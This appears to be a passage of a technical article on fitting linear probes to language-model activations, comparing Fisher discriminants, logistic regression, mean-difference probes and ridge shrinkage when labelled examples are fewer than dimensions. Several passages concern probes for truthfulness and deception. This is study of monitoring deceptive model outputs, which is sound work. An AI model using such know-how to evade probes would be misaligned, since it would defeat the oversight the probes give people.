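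In the running example, the quadratic part has about 8.4 million distinct coefficients, as many as the covariance matrix, while the linear part has 4,096. The quadratic part also requires estimating two covariance matrices from 100 examples each, whereas Fisher's method estimates one from 200.

### Logistic regression assumes less and needs more data

Under the shared-covariance model, the log-odds of a positive label are ℓ(x) plus a constant, which is the form that logistic regression fits, so both methods find the same direction given unlimited data. Logistic regression assumes only that the log-odds are linear in the activations, so it can remain correct when the Gaussian model is wrong.

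In 1975, Efron calculated how much efficiency logistic regression loses through this generality when the Gaussian model holds. He compared the two methods' excess error, which is their error above the lowest possible rate. Both excesses shrink in proportion to 1/n, so their ratio is the number of examples Fisher's method needs for each one that logistic regression needs. In the figures that Lee and Wang reprint for balanced classes, the ratio is 0.995 at Δ = 1, 0.899 at Δ = 2, 0.641 at Δ = 3 and 0.343 at Δ = 4. At Δ = 3, then, Fisher's method does as well with 641 examples as logistic regression does with 1,000.

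The gap grows with Δ because logistic regression learns mostly from examples whose class is uncertain. If it assigns an example probability p, the information from that example is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Efron's ratios imply that the average of p(1 − p) is 0.20 at Δ = 1 but only 0.05 at Δ = 3. Fisher's method also uses the clear cases to estimate the means and spread, which is an advantage only if those cases follow the Gaussian model.

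*Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) states that unequal classes generally widen the gap. Lee and Wang's ratio is 0.511 with many dimensions, Δ = 3 and a 90:10 split.

Efron's result describes the limit in which the number of dimensions stays fixed and the number of examples grows. Lee and Wang's simulations, with five dimensions and 50 to 1,000 examples, agreed well with it. Efron's result does not cover 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, where S has no inverse and logistic regression can usually separate the training labels perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker point out that when the labels are separable and the penalty shrinks to zero, a logistic probe tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the training classes, which is generally not the Fisher direction.

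Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, addressed small samples by comparing logistic regression with naive Bayes, which models each dimension separately within each class. For continuous data, their version of naive Bayes is Fisher's method with every correlation set to zero. Logistic regression has the lower error with enough data, since it converges to the best linear classifier. But the number of examples it needs to approach its limiting error can grow in proportion to d, while naive Bayes may need a number proportional only to log d to approach its own.

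The logarithm comes from estimating each mean and variance separately. The chance that an estimate is far off falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a modest increase in examples keeps thousands of estimates accurate at once. Accurate classification also requires that a fixed share of the dimensions carry information about the label and that the dimensions not depend on each other too strongly. In 15 experiments on standard datasets, Ng and Jordan also found that naive Bayes often did better at first, but logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the training set grew.

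This result is favourable for small samples, but it doesn't support using the full Fisher direction, which depends on the correlations between dimensions. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) shows that, once every dimension has unit variance, ignoring these correlations loses no accuracy only when the mean difference is an eigenvector of Σ.

Lee and Wang simulated the trade-off with 100 examples in 100 dimensions. They set Δ = 2, which makes the lowest possible error 15.9%, and let the class means differ in only one coordinate. With uncorrelated dimensions, the diagonal rule's error was 8.5 percentage points above this minimum, and penalised logistic regression's was 15.7 points above it. When every pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.5, the diagonal rule's excess error rose to 24.5 points and logistic regression's fell to 13.4. A rule using a mixture of the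 diagonal and full covariance had an excess error below 10 points in both cases. These are best-case figures, because Lee and Wang tuned each method using the true error. When they spread the mean difference evenly over all 100 uncorrelated dimensions, the three methods' errors were within a percentage point of each other.

### Do activations fit the model?

Ying and colleagues measured the shape of probe scores in Llama-3.3-70B at four layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at one layer each. Their 24 datasets cover truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. Within each class, 73% of the score distributions had a skewness between −0.5 and 0.5, and 79% had an excess kurtosis between −1 and 1. For comparison, a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which looks Gaussian, has an excess kurtosis of 1.

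They also tested the AUROC formula, mostly on probes trained on one dataset and applied to another. They computed the separation s on half of the new data and measured AUROC on the other half. The measured AUROC was close to Φ(s/√2) without fitting any parameters, which is good evidence that the formula is usable in practice. However, they averaged activations over all the tokens of a response, which tends to make distributions more Gaussian, so the formula may be less accurate for probes on a single token.

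The Fisher distances in the same paper need more caution. They range from 22 to over 2,700, and even a true distance of 22 would mean an error rate below 10⁻²⁷, which no dataset of labelled text can support. Ying and colleagues computed the distances on the training half of the data, which for the largest model has at most about 4,000 examples in 8,192 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated distance can be almost arbitrarily large.

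Gaussian scores do not imply equal covariances. The best evidence on whether the covariances are equal comes from *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studies how 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters represent whether an answer is correct. Cho and colleagues reduced the activations to a few dimensions chosen for their covariance with the label, then compared a linear probe with classifiers that can use more than a shift in means, including Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and a kernel support vector machine. Across nine models, all of these classifiers came within 0.02 AUROC of the linear probe. Cho and colleagues conclude that correct and incorrect answers differ in mean rather than in covariance. Lee, Seo and Lim's result, in which none of twelve more complicated probes beat logistic regression, is consistent with this conclusion.

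The first step weakens Cho and colleagues' test, though. A direction along which the classes have the same mean but different spreads has no covariance with the label, so the reduction tends to discard the differences that a quadratic rule would use. Their finding also doesn't justify ignoring the shared covariance, because in the full residual stream the plain mean difference reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91, compared with 0.80 to 0.97 for logistic probes.

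Evidence against the Gaussian model is scattered. Ying and colleagues found some score distributions with very heavy tails, mostly in a dataset of sycophantic lies, where a model says false things to agree with the user. Sadeghi and Becker found that in Gemma-3-12B the mean difference has a large component that is useless for both probing and steering. This is a problem for a mean-difference probe. It doesn't contradict the Gaussian model, which allows for directions with very large variance as long as both classes share it, and Fisher's formula gives such directions little weight. (Whether a regularised version still does so depends on the regularisation.)

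Classes made of several clusters are probably a more serious problem. Cho and colleagues looked for clusters by giving each class two or three centres instead of one, and AUROC fell by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. They take this as a sign that each class is a single cluster. But they used one dataset of common misconceptions, and a category such as "deception" covers more varied behaviour. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues found that separate probes for each type of deception could gain far more than one universal probe, as one would expect if the types form different clusters.

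Scores along the Fisher direction can look Gaussian even when the positive class is a mixture of distinct types. Suppose the negatives are Gaussian, centred at the origin with unit variance in all directions, and the positives consist of six equally common types, each shifted by 3 along its own axis. A probe for any one type has an AUROC of 0.983. The Fisher direction for the whole class weights the six axes equally, so all six types have the same average score along it and the positive scores look perfectly Gaussian. However, their mean is only 3/√6 ≈ 1.22 standard deviations from that of the negatives, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

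Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, report the clearest gains from going beyond a weighted sum. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts in four models, starting from a linear probe and adding products of two or more activation dimensions. Accuracy rose by up to 10% over the linear probe for some models and kinds of harmful prompt, though this was the largest gain among many comparisons. The linear score was enough for most prompts, since they could match the full classifier by computing the extra terms only when the simpler score was uncertain, which took only slightly more compute on average than the linear probe.

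Their quadratic term is restricted to a weighted sum of squared linear scores, and each square adds only d + 1 weights. In the running example, ten squares would add 40,970 weights instead of 8.4 million. Oldfield and colleagues had about 69,000 prompts to fit theirs. With 200 labelled examples, ten squares would add about 205 weights per label to the linear probe's 20.

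## What fails when examples are fewer than dimensions

The optimality results so far assume known Σ and δ. A real probe uses estimates computed from n labelled examples, S for the covariance and δ̂ for the mean difference. The harm from estimation error depends mainly on the number of dimensions per example, γ = d/n, which is about 20 in the running example. The effects are easiest to follow by starting with a large n and then reducing it.

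### More examples than dimensions

While n is comfortably above d, S has an inverse and Fisher's formula works as written. Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, calculated its error on new data when n and d are both large and the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. For balanced classes their result becomes

error = Φ( −Δ²√(1 − γ) / (2√(Δ² + 4γ)) ).

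At γ = 0 this is the optimal error rate, Φ(−Δ/2). The term 4γ comes from noise in the class means. Each mean is an average of n/2 examples, so δ̂ equals δ plus noise with covariance (4/n)Σ. Measured in within-class standard deviations, the squared length of this noise is 4/n per dimension, or 4γ in total. The noise leaves the average separation of the scores at Δ² but raises their variance from Δ² to Δ² + 4γ.

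The factor √(1 − γ) comes from noise in the covariance estimate S. Although S equals Σ on average, for Gaussian data S⁻¹ averages roughly Σ⁻¹/(1 − γ), and S⁻¹ΣS⁻¹, which determines the variance of the scores, averages roughly Σ⁻¹/(1 − γ)³. The separation of the class means therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) and the standard deviation of the scores by 1/(1 − γ)^1.5, so the ratio of separation to standard deviation is multiplied by √(1 − γ).

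Wang and Jiang also give the error when only one of the two estimates is noisy. For Δ = 3 the formulas yield:

| d/n | Noise in the means only | Noise in the covariance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 7.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 14.4% | 16.9% |
| 0.9 | 10.2% | 31.8% | 34.4% |

In this range, error in the estimated covariance causes most of the loss in AUROC. At d/n = 0.9, a probe that should have an AUROC of 0.983 has one of about 0.71.

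Bian and Tao (2012), in *Asymptotic Generalization Bound of Fisher's Linear Discriminant Analysis*, point out that the loss from estimating the covariance does not depend on the true covariance Σ. This is because Fisher's method is invariant to whitening, and whitening with Σ turns every problem into one with uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance. They also note that n has to grow only in proportion to d, even though the number of covariance entries grows with d².

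The constant of proportionality is still large. To get the error below 10% at Δ = 3, the formula requires almost five examples per dimension, or about 20,000 for a model of width 4,096. Counting every token as an example does not solve this problem, because tokens from the same reply are far from independent.

When the classes are unequal in size, the error rate is higher for the smaller class, because noise in its mean biases the threshold. For example, when n is ten times d, Δ = 3, and a tenth of the examples are positive, Wang and Jiang's general formula gives an error rate of 11.3% on positives and 7.0% on negatives.

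### Training data overstate the separation

The same noise that makes the probe worse on new data makes it look better on the training data. There, the class means lie √(δ̂'S⁻¹δ̂) within-class standard deviations apart along the estimated direction. This is the usual estimate of the Fisher distance, and it is too large for two reasons. The squared length of δ̂ includes the 4γ of noise, and S⁻¹ is too large on average. The expected square is about

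(Δ² + 4γ)/(1 − γ).

Suppose d = 1,000, n = 2,000, and the classes do not differ at all. The exact expectation of the squared Fisher distance estimate is (4d/n)(n − 2)/(n − d − 3) = 2 × 1,998/997 ≈ 4. The estimated distance is therefore about 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, although no probe can do better than 0.5. With n = 1,111, so that γ = 0.9, the estimated distance between two identical classes is about 6 standard deviations.

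The gap is also wide when the classes really differ. With Δ = 3 and γ = 0.5, the probe's separation is about 4.7 on the training data and 1.9 on new data, which correspond to AUROCs of 0.9995 and 0.91.

### The error peaks where n equals d

As γ approaches 1, the error formula approaches 50%. To see why, suppose the dimensions are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The eigenvalues of Σ are then all 1, but those of S spread between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)². They range from 0.086 to 2.9 at γ = 0.5, and from 0.0026 to 3.8 at γ = 0.9. Inverting S gives the direction with eigenvalue 0.0026 a weight of about 380, when its weight should be 1. A few directions that vary little in the training sample by chance then dominate the score.

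When n is less than d, many weight vectors reproduce the class codes of Fisher's least-squares version exactly. The usual choice is the shortest, called the pseudo-Fisher discriminant. Its error peaks at n ≈ d. The error is lower with more examples and, at first, with fewer. According to *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022), researchers first saw the peak with this classifier in 1989. The same shape later became well known in neural networks as double descent. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) credits Duin with what was probably the first empirical demonstration.

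*The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) recounts an explanation by Raudys and Duin. When n is below d, each new example lowers the error by improving the estimated means and letting the classifier use one more dimension. But it also moves the smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance estimate closer to zero, where they are hard to estimate and have a large effect on the inverse. In the example with equal variances, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between about 12 and 31 at n = 200 and d = 4,096, and the smallest of them approach zero as n approaches 4,096.

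For uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance, the error formula below n = d is almost the same as the one above it, with √(1 − n/d) in place of √(1 − d/n). With d = 4,096 and Δ = 3, the error is 32% at 200 examples, falls to 21% at about 1,460, rises to 50% at 4,096, and does not return to 21% until about 6,500. Adding 2,500 labels to an initial 1,460 would therefore make the probe much worse. The plain mean difference has no such peak, and its error at n = 4,096 would be 10.6%.

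### Data piling

The shortest solution exists because S is singular. Subtracting the class means removes one degree of freedom per class, so S has rank n − 2, or 198 in the running example. The other 3,898 dimensions form its null space, the set of directions w with Sw = 0.

If w is in the null space of S_W, the within-class sum of squares w'S_W w is zero, so all positive training examples get exactly the same score, and so do all negative ones. Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, studied the direction that puts the largest distance between these two scores. That direction is Pδ̂, where P is the projection onto the null space, and the distance is the length of Pδ̂.

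For continuous data, this length is positive with probability 1. Fisher's criterion divides a positive number by zero along this direction, so its maximum on the training data is infinite.

This happens even when the labels are meaningless. If 200 activations have uncorrelated dimensions with a variance of 1, and a random half are labeled positive, the squared distance between the two piles is on average (4/200) × 3,898 ≈ 78, so the piles are about 8.8 true standard deviations apart. On new data, the same direction has an AUROC of 0.5.

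New examples do not pile up, because Σ determines their variance along Pδ̂. *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models* (Kim, Ahn and Jung, 2022) describes an exception. New examples can also form two piles if d grows while n stays fixed and the length of the mean difference grows with √d. They do so on the maximal data piling direction only if no direction's variance grows as fast as d. Otherwise they spread out, and the dominant directions have to be removed before two piles can form. Activations have a few directions with very large variance, so they are probably closer to the case where new examples spread out.

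Data piling also explains the implausibly large Fisher distances that Ying and colleagues computed on their training data. Those training sets have at most about 2,000 examples, while the narrowest of the three models has a width of 3,584. Every training set therefore had fewer examples than dimensions, and without regularisation every distance would have been infinite.

A very small ridge probably keeps the distances finite. Ying and colleagues used (S + λI)⁻¹δ̂ with λ = 10⁻⁶ for the Fisher direction. If they computed the distances in the same way, the null space alone contributes ‖Pδ̂‖²/λ to the squared distance, so the distance is at least 1,000 times the length of Pδ̂. With a ridge of 10⁻⁸, this lower bound would be ten times larger.

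They use the large distances to explain why a single curve relates the similarity of two probes to AUROC across all their datasets. This part of the explanation needs better estimates, but the curve's good fit was measured on held-out data and doesn't depend on the explanation.

### Three ways to replace the missing inverse

Software will usually return some direction even when S is singular, and the result depends on what it uses in place of S⁻¹.

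One can add a ridge λI to S and let λ tend to 0. The matrix (S + λI)⁻¹ multiplies the null-space part of δ̂ by 1/λ, while the multipliers for the rest stay bounded. The null-space part therefore dominates, and the direction tends to that of Pδ̂.

The pseudo-inverse of the total scatter, S_T, gives the same direction. A pseudo-inverse inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of a matrix and leaves the zeros at zero. Since S_T = S_W + cδ̂δ̂' with c = n₁n₂/n, and S_W Pδ̂ = 0,

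S_T Pδ̂ = c‖Pδ̂‖² δ̂.

So a multiple of Pδ̂ solves S_T w = δ̂. Because this multiple also lies in the span of the centred training data, it is the pseudo-inverse solution, which is the pseudo-Fisher discriminant.

The most natural substitute seems to be S⁺, the pseudo-inverse of S itself. It sets the null-space part of δ̂ to zero, which removes the component that separates the training classes perfectly. This leaves only the part of the mean difference that lies within the 198 directions of within-class variation.

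For the running example with Δ = 3, uncorrelated dimensions and equal variances, the three compare as follows:

| Replacement for S⁻¹ | Separation on training data | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| (S + λI)⁻¹ with λ → 0 | infinite | 32% |
| Pseudo-inverse of S_T | infinite | 32% |
| Pseudo-inverse of S | about 0.5 | 46% |

The mean difference also has an error of 32% here, because with equal variances there is no covariance structure to exploit. S⁺ does badly because it keeps only 198 of 4,096 dimensions and so loses about 95% of the signal. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, and S⁺ loses less if the classes differ along those directions. But it still discards the low-variance directions that give Fisher's method its advantage over the mean difference.

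### An exact degeneracy under balanced sampling

*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* proves that a related shortcut can remove all the class information instead of most of it. The proof covers a family of seven kernel discriminant methods that combine total, between-class and within-class scatter in different ways. Kernel methods use an n × n matrix of similarities between examples instead of the d × d covariance.

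In that form, within-class scatter enters through a matrix W that depends only on the labels. If all L classes have the same number of examples, W subtracts each class's mean and multiplies the result by 1/L. Subtracting means is a projection, so W has only two distinct eigenvalues, 0 and 1/L. For 100 deceptive and 100 honest replies, the eigenvalue 0 occurs twice and 1/2 occurs 198 times. The corresponding between-class matrix B is nonzero only on the subspace where W is zero.

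Several of the methods divide by within-class scatter, which the original implementation did with a pseudo-inverse. One of them uses Fisher's own criterion, maximising between-class relative to within-class scatter. When examples are fewer than dimensions, the matrix it uses to rank directions is exactly zero, so no direction ranks above another. Another method maximises total relative to within-class scatter, but every candidate direction then has the same eigenvalue, exactly L, the number of classes. On real data with 77 classes, the measured eigenvalues were 77 to within about 10⁻¹⁰.

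Balanced classes produce the exact ties, but the matrix is zero even when the classes are unequal in size. B still lies entirely in the null space of W, so the pseudo-inverse of W maps it to zero.

The fault went unnoticed in part because an expected result looked like a bug. An early version of the code added a small ridge, and three of the methods then returned identical accuracies. A pseudo-inverse replaced the ridge to fix this, but the later analysis showed that a vanishing ridge should produce identical accuracies.

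Rerunning the same computation with 16, 8 and 1 processor threads gives the clearest practical evidence. The number of threads changes the order in which a computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors but should not affect the results. Test accuracy moved by up to 12 percentage points for the methods with ties, and by up to 57 for the method with the zero matrix. When a matrix is zero, only rounding errors determine its computed leading directions. The versions with a ridge gave identical accuracies at all three thread counts, in all twelve combinations of dataset and embedding model.

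Those accuracies are for text classification by nearest neighbour on projected sentence embeddings, but the algebra does not depend on where the vectors come from. A separate check on residual-stream activations, recorded while a language model was generating text, found the same loss of rank and the same collapse of the eigenvalues to machine precision. Anyone who fits a Fisher probe with few labels can therefore easily test for this problem by changing the number of threads. If the accuracy changes, the code is probably inverting a singular matrix.

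### Noise in the means and noise in the covariance

Bickel and Levina (2004) proved the best-known negative result about Fisher's method in high dimensions, in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*. According to the summary in Baek (2022), *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions*, the error tends to one half, no better than guessing, as d/n grows without limit. Wang and Jiang describe the analysis as minimax, meaning that it concerns the worst case over a set of possible means and covariances. A particular probe with d/n = 20 can still do better than guessing. In the idealised example above, such a probe had an error of 32% with a vanishing ridge and 46% with S⁺.

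Bickel and Levina also showed that naive Bayes, which ignores all correlations, does much better under broad conditions. But Fan and Fan showed in 2008 that even this rule can do as poorly as guessing if it uses every dimension, because small errors in thousands of estimated means can add up. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* lists both the inverse covariance and the noise in the means as difficulties, and calls the first more severe.

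The mean-difference probe isolates the noise in the means, since it uses no covariance estimate. Wang and Jiang give its error for balanced classes as approximately

Φ( −‖δ‖² / (2√(δ'Σδ + (4/n) tr(Σ²))) ),

where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of Σ. The first term under the root is the variance of the scores if one knew δ exactly. The second comes from the error in δ̂. That error has covariance (4/n)Σ, and the new example it multiplies has covariance Σ, so the two together contribute (4/n)tr(Σ²) to the variance.

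No term in this formula diverges at n = d, so the error of the mean difference does not peak there. If all variances are equal and all correlations are zero, its error formula is Fisher's without the factor √(1 − γ), so the mean difference has lower error at every sample size. When dimensions are correlated, ignoring the correlations increases its error by an amount that depends on the eigenvalues of Σ and the direction of δ.

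### Effective rank

The problem is less severe for language models than in any of the worked examples with equal variances, because real activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. A common measure of that number is the effective rank, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²). It equals d when all eigenvalues of Σ are equal, and r when r of them are equal and the rest are zero.

If all the variation and the whole mean difference lie in 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, one can delete the other 3,996 without losing anything. With 200 examples, the ratio of dimensions to examples is then 0.5 instead of about 20. At Δ = 3, errors in the estimated means alone give a classification error of 8.7% instead of 32%. Fisher's method, which also has to estimate the covariance, has an error of 16.9%.

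When n is above d, the plain inverse gains nothing from variances that are small but not zero, because Bian and Tao's factor of 1 − γ applies whatever the eigenvalues are. Dividing by a tiny variance makes a direction count as much as any other. Methods that avoid such divisions, including the ridge, do benefit from small variances.

How much a low effective rank helps the mean difference also depends on where the classes differ. Suppose ten directions have a within-class variance of 100 and the other 4,086 have a variance of 0.1, which gives an effective rank of about 20. As before, Δ = 3 and n = 200. If the classes differ only along the ten strong directions, ‖δ‖² is 900 and the mean difference achieves a separation of 2.97, close to the full Fisher distance of 3. If they differ only along the weak directions, ‖δ‖² is 0.9, while the noise term (4/n)tr(Σ²) is about 2,000. The separation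 is then 0.02 and the AUROC is 0.51. With 4,096 equal variances, the separation would be 0.94 and the AUROC 0.75, so the low effective rank makes the mean difference far worse in this second case.

The data piling direction does surprisingly well in this example. A rough calculation gives it a separation of about 2.9 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, which correspond to AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.68. It outperforms the mean difference in the second case because it gives the ten strong directions little weight.

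It also avoids extreme weights, because the weak directions act like a ridge. Each training example has a component in the 4,086 weak directions with a squared length of about 409, and these components are nearly at right angles to one another. They therefore add about 409/200 ≈ 2 to every nonzero eigenvalue of S, as a ridge of strength 2 would. This fits a finding that Kim and colleagues attribute to Ahn and Marron, that the maximal data piling direction classifies better than classical linear methods when variables are strongly correlated.

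Measured spectra for probing datasets are scarce. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) put the effective dimensionality of their Llama-3.3-70B activations below 100 in one passage and below 200 in another, out of 8,192, but do not explain how they measured it. If they used the formula above, the low values are not just an artefact of sample size. An estimate from n examples can never exceed about n, but most of their datasets for single types of truth have about 1,200 examples, which would give an estimate of about 1,050 if all 8,192 dimensions had equal variance.

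Another finding from the same study is less favourable to the mean difference. When Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues plotted activations along the directions of highest variance, true and false statements were thoroughly mixed. They conclude that the truth directions lie in lower-variance parts of the space. This is closer to the second case of the example, where the high-variance directions add noise but little signal. It may also explain why Cho and colleagues' mean-difference probes did worse than their logistic probes in the full residual stream.

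An effective rank of 100 to 200 is not small compared with 200 labels. If a probe kept only that many leading directions and inverted their covariance without a ridge, its ratio of dimensions to examples would be between 0.5 and 1. Over that range, the error for Δ = 3 rises from 17% to 50%.

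## Shrinking the covariance estimate

The standard remedy for a singular or unstable covariance estimate is to pull it towards a simpler matrix before inverting it. The plainest version adds the same amount λ to every diagonal entry of S and uses

w(λ) = (S + λI)⁻¹δ̂.

As λ grows from zero, the probe's direction moves from the data piling direction (if there are fewer examples than dimensions) to the mean difference δ̂.

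### Which directions the ridge damps

Let the vectors v_k be the eigenvectors of S with positive eigenvalues e_k, and let P be the projection onto the null space of S. Multiplying w(λ) by λ, which does not change its direction, gives

λw(λ) = Pδ̂ + Σ_k [λ/(e_k + λ)] (v_k'δ̂) v_k.

The ridge leaves the null-space component of the mean difference unchanged. It multiplies the component along v_k by λ/(e_k + λ), where e_k is the variance along v_k. This halves the component if the variance equals λ, reduces it to 1% if the variance is 99λ, and barely changes it if the variance is much smaller than λ.

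In the running example, 198 directions carry all the sampled variance, so their eigenvalues average 4,096/198 ≈ 20.7 times τ, the average variance per dimension. A ridge of λ = τ still damps these directions heavily: one with the average eigenvalue keeps only 5% of its mean difference, compared with 33% at λ = 10τ and 83% at λ = 100τ.

The effect of λ depends on which directions separate the classes. The earlier example had 200 labels, Δ = 3, ten directions of variance 100 and 4,086 of variance 0.1, so τ ≈ 0.34. If the classes differ only along the ten high-variance directions, AUROC is about 0.98 across the whole path. If they differ only along the low-variance ones, an approximation for large n and d gives an AUROC of 0.66 at λ = τ, 0.59 at 10τ and 0.52 at 100τ, compared with 0.51 for the mean difference.

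Sadeghi and Becker measured this path on real activations at 13 values of λ from τ/1,000 to 1,000τ. They fitted the directions on one part of the data and computed AUROC on the rest. The truthfulness texts were questions followed by true or false answers, and the sentiment texts were positive and negative reviews. The table shows the best AUROC and the values of λ whose AUROC was within one standard error of it.

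| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Best λ | Best λ with the second set of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | τ to 3τ |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.961 | τ | τ to 3τ |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 0.3τ to τ |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.966 | 3τ | 3τ to 10τ |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.978 | τ | 3τ |

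At the mean-difference end of the path, AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.89. This large loss suggests that much of the signal lies outside the directions of highest variance, as in the second case of the example.

The peak near τ is less consistent than the first set of texts suggests. In the second set, Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering. The probe's truthfulness texts barely changed, with a line break replacing the space between question and answer. For sentiment, the probe used the steering prompts, which were the first 24 words of a review followed by a fixed phrase. The best λ for Llama rose tenfold, and the best AUROC for sentiment fell by 0.014 to 0.025 across the three models. Since the reviews were shortened and given the phrase at the same time, it is unclear which change moved the peak.

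Comparing models requires expressing λ in units of τ, because τ is about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. A ridge of 0.01 is therefore a moderate setting in Llama and practically no ridge in Gemma.

### Computing the path with an n-by-n matrix

Solving for w(λ) directly requires a d × d matrix, but with few examples a much smaller one is enough. Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the training activations minus their class means, so that S = X'X/(n − 2), and write a = (n − 2)λ. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

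(X'X + aI)X' = X'(XX' + aI).

This moves the inverse from the d × d matrix X'X to the n × n matrix XX', and leads to

w(λ) = (1/λ) [δ̂ − X'(XX' + aI)⁻¹Xδ̂].

Multiplying the bracket by X'X + aI confirms the result, since the first term becomes X'Xδ̂ + aδ̂, the second becomes X'Xδ̂, and their difference is aδ̂.

For d = 4,096 and n = 200, the direct route takes about 3.4 billion arithmetic operations to form S and 23 billion to solve the system. The small route takes about 164 million to form XX', 3 million to solve the system and 3 million for the remaining products, which is roughly 150 times fewer operations in total. In double precision, the matrix to store shrinks from 134 megabytes to 320 kilobytes.

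The saving is greater when fitting many ridge strengths λ. After one eigendecomposition of XX', each new λ needs only n divisions and a product with X', or under two million operations, so trying dozens of values adds very little computation. Treder's shortcut for cross-validation also gives the held-out errors. Once n exceeds d, the direct route takes less computation.

### The error along the path

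Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derive the error of the ridge rule for large n and d with a fixed ratio γ = d/n. They assume Gaussian classes with a shared covariance whose eigenvalues stay within fixed bounds. They also treat the mean difference as random, with independent coordinates, so it has no systematic relation to the high- or low-variance directions.

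Their formula needs the strength of the signal and three averages. Let L² be the expected squared length of half the mean difference. Let m be the average of 1/(e + λ) over the d eigenvalues e of S, including the zeros. Let v and v₂ be the averages of 1/(g + λ) and 1/(g + λ)² over the n eigenvalues g of XX'/(n − 2). For balanced classes the error tends to Φ(−Θ), where

Θ = L²λmv / √( L²(v − λv₂)/γ + v₂/v² − 1 ).

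The first term under the root is the variance that the true mean difference contributes to the scores, and the rest comes from noise in the estimated means. The formula reduces to the error formula for the mean difference as λ goes to infinity, and to the one for the plain inverse as λ goes to zero with γ < 1.

When the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best λ is infinite, because there is no covariance structure to learn. But a small ridge removes most of the error peak at n = d. For Δ = 3, the formula gives an error of 50% without a ridge, 20% at λ = 0.1τ, 12.4% at λ = τ and 10.7% at λ = 10τ. The mean difference has an error of 10.6%.

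When dimensions are correlated, a moderate λ can work better than either extreme. Dobriban and Wager simulated 500 examples in 500 dimensions, with correlations that decay geometrically with the distance between coordinates. Strong correlations between neighbouring coordinates made better class separation possible, but only with a small positive ridge. Their formula closely matched the simulated errors.

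They also found that no single summary of the covariance determines the error. Two simulated problems had the same best possible error, 1%, and similar condition numbers (the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue), yet the ridge rule did far worse on one than on the other. The error depends on all the eigenvalues, so a researcher can't set λ from the condition number alone.

Knowing the signal strength isn't enough to choose the best λ either. For ridge regression with noise of variance 1, Dobriban and Wager's best penalty is γ divided by the expected squared length of the true weights, so it falls to zero as the signal grows. For classification, the best λ instead approaches a value that depends on the eigenvalues and γ. In their example with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, it rises as the signal gets stronger. Ridge regression on class labels gives the same direction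 as the ridge discriminant, but the regression formula doesn't apply there because it assumes that a linear model with random weights generated the outcomes, which isn't true of Gaussian classes.

In practice, the remaining option is to cross-validate over a grid of multiples of τ. The formula is a less reliable guide for activations because a few of their variances are enormous, which fits poorly with the assumption of bounded eigenvalues.

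### When the best ridge is negative

A ridge λ normally compensates for eigenvalues of S that are too small. With few examples and a handful of very strong directions, the nonzero eigenvalues can be too large instead, and then the best λ is negative.

In the example with ten strong directions, the 4,086 weak directions add about 2 to every nonzero eigenvalue of S and tilt the leading sample eigenvectors slightly away from the true strong directions. Even when the probe removes everything along these eigenvectors, about 2% of the mean difference along the true strong directions remains. The ideal weight on the strong directions, relative to the weak ones, is 0.1/100, or 0.1%, so the strong directions still have about 20 times too much influence.

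A slightly negative λ makes the factor λ/(e_k + λ) negative. The probe then subtracts slightly more than the whole component along each sample eigenvector, which cancels some of what remained because of the tilt.

Chang, Ahn and Jung (2021), in *Double data piling leads to perfect classification*, proved that this correction can be exact in a limiting case. They keep n fixed while d grows, and let a few variances and the squared length of the mean difference grow in proportion to d. The best λ is then the negative of the amount the weak directions add to the eigenvalues. In the limit, all new examples from the same class receive the same score, so the classifier makes no errors, and no other value of λ achieves this. The result requires part of the mean difference to lie outside the strong directions.

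The ordinary ridge formula cannot safely reach that value of λ, because the smaller eigenvalues of S cluster around −λ there. Whenever −λ crosses an eigenvalue, w(λ) turns to the corresponding eigenvector and flips sign. Chang and colleagues avoid this by applying the negative ridge only to the leading eigenvectors and dropping the other sampled directions. They note that Tsigler and Bartlett had found a similar condition for a negative penalty in regression, that there be far fewer strong directions than examples.

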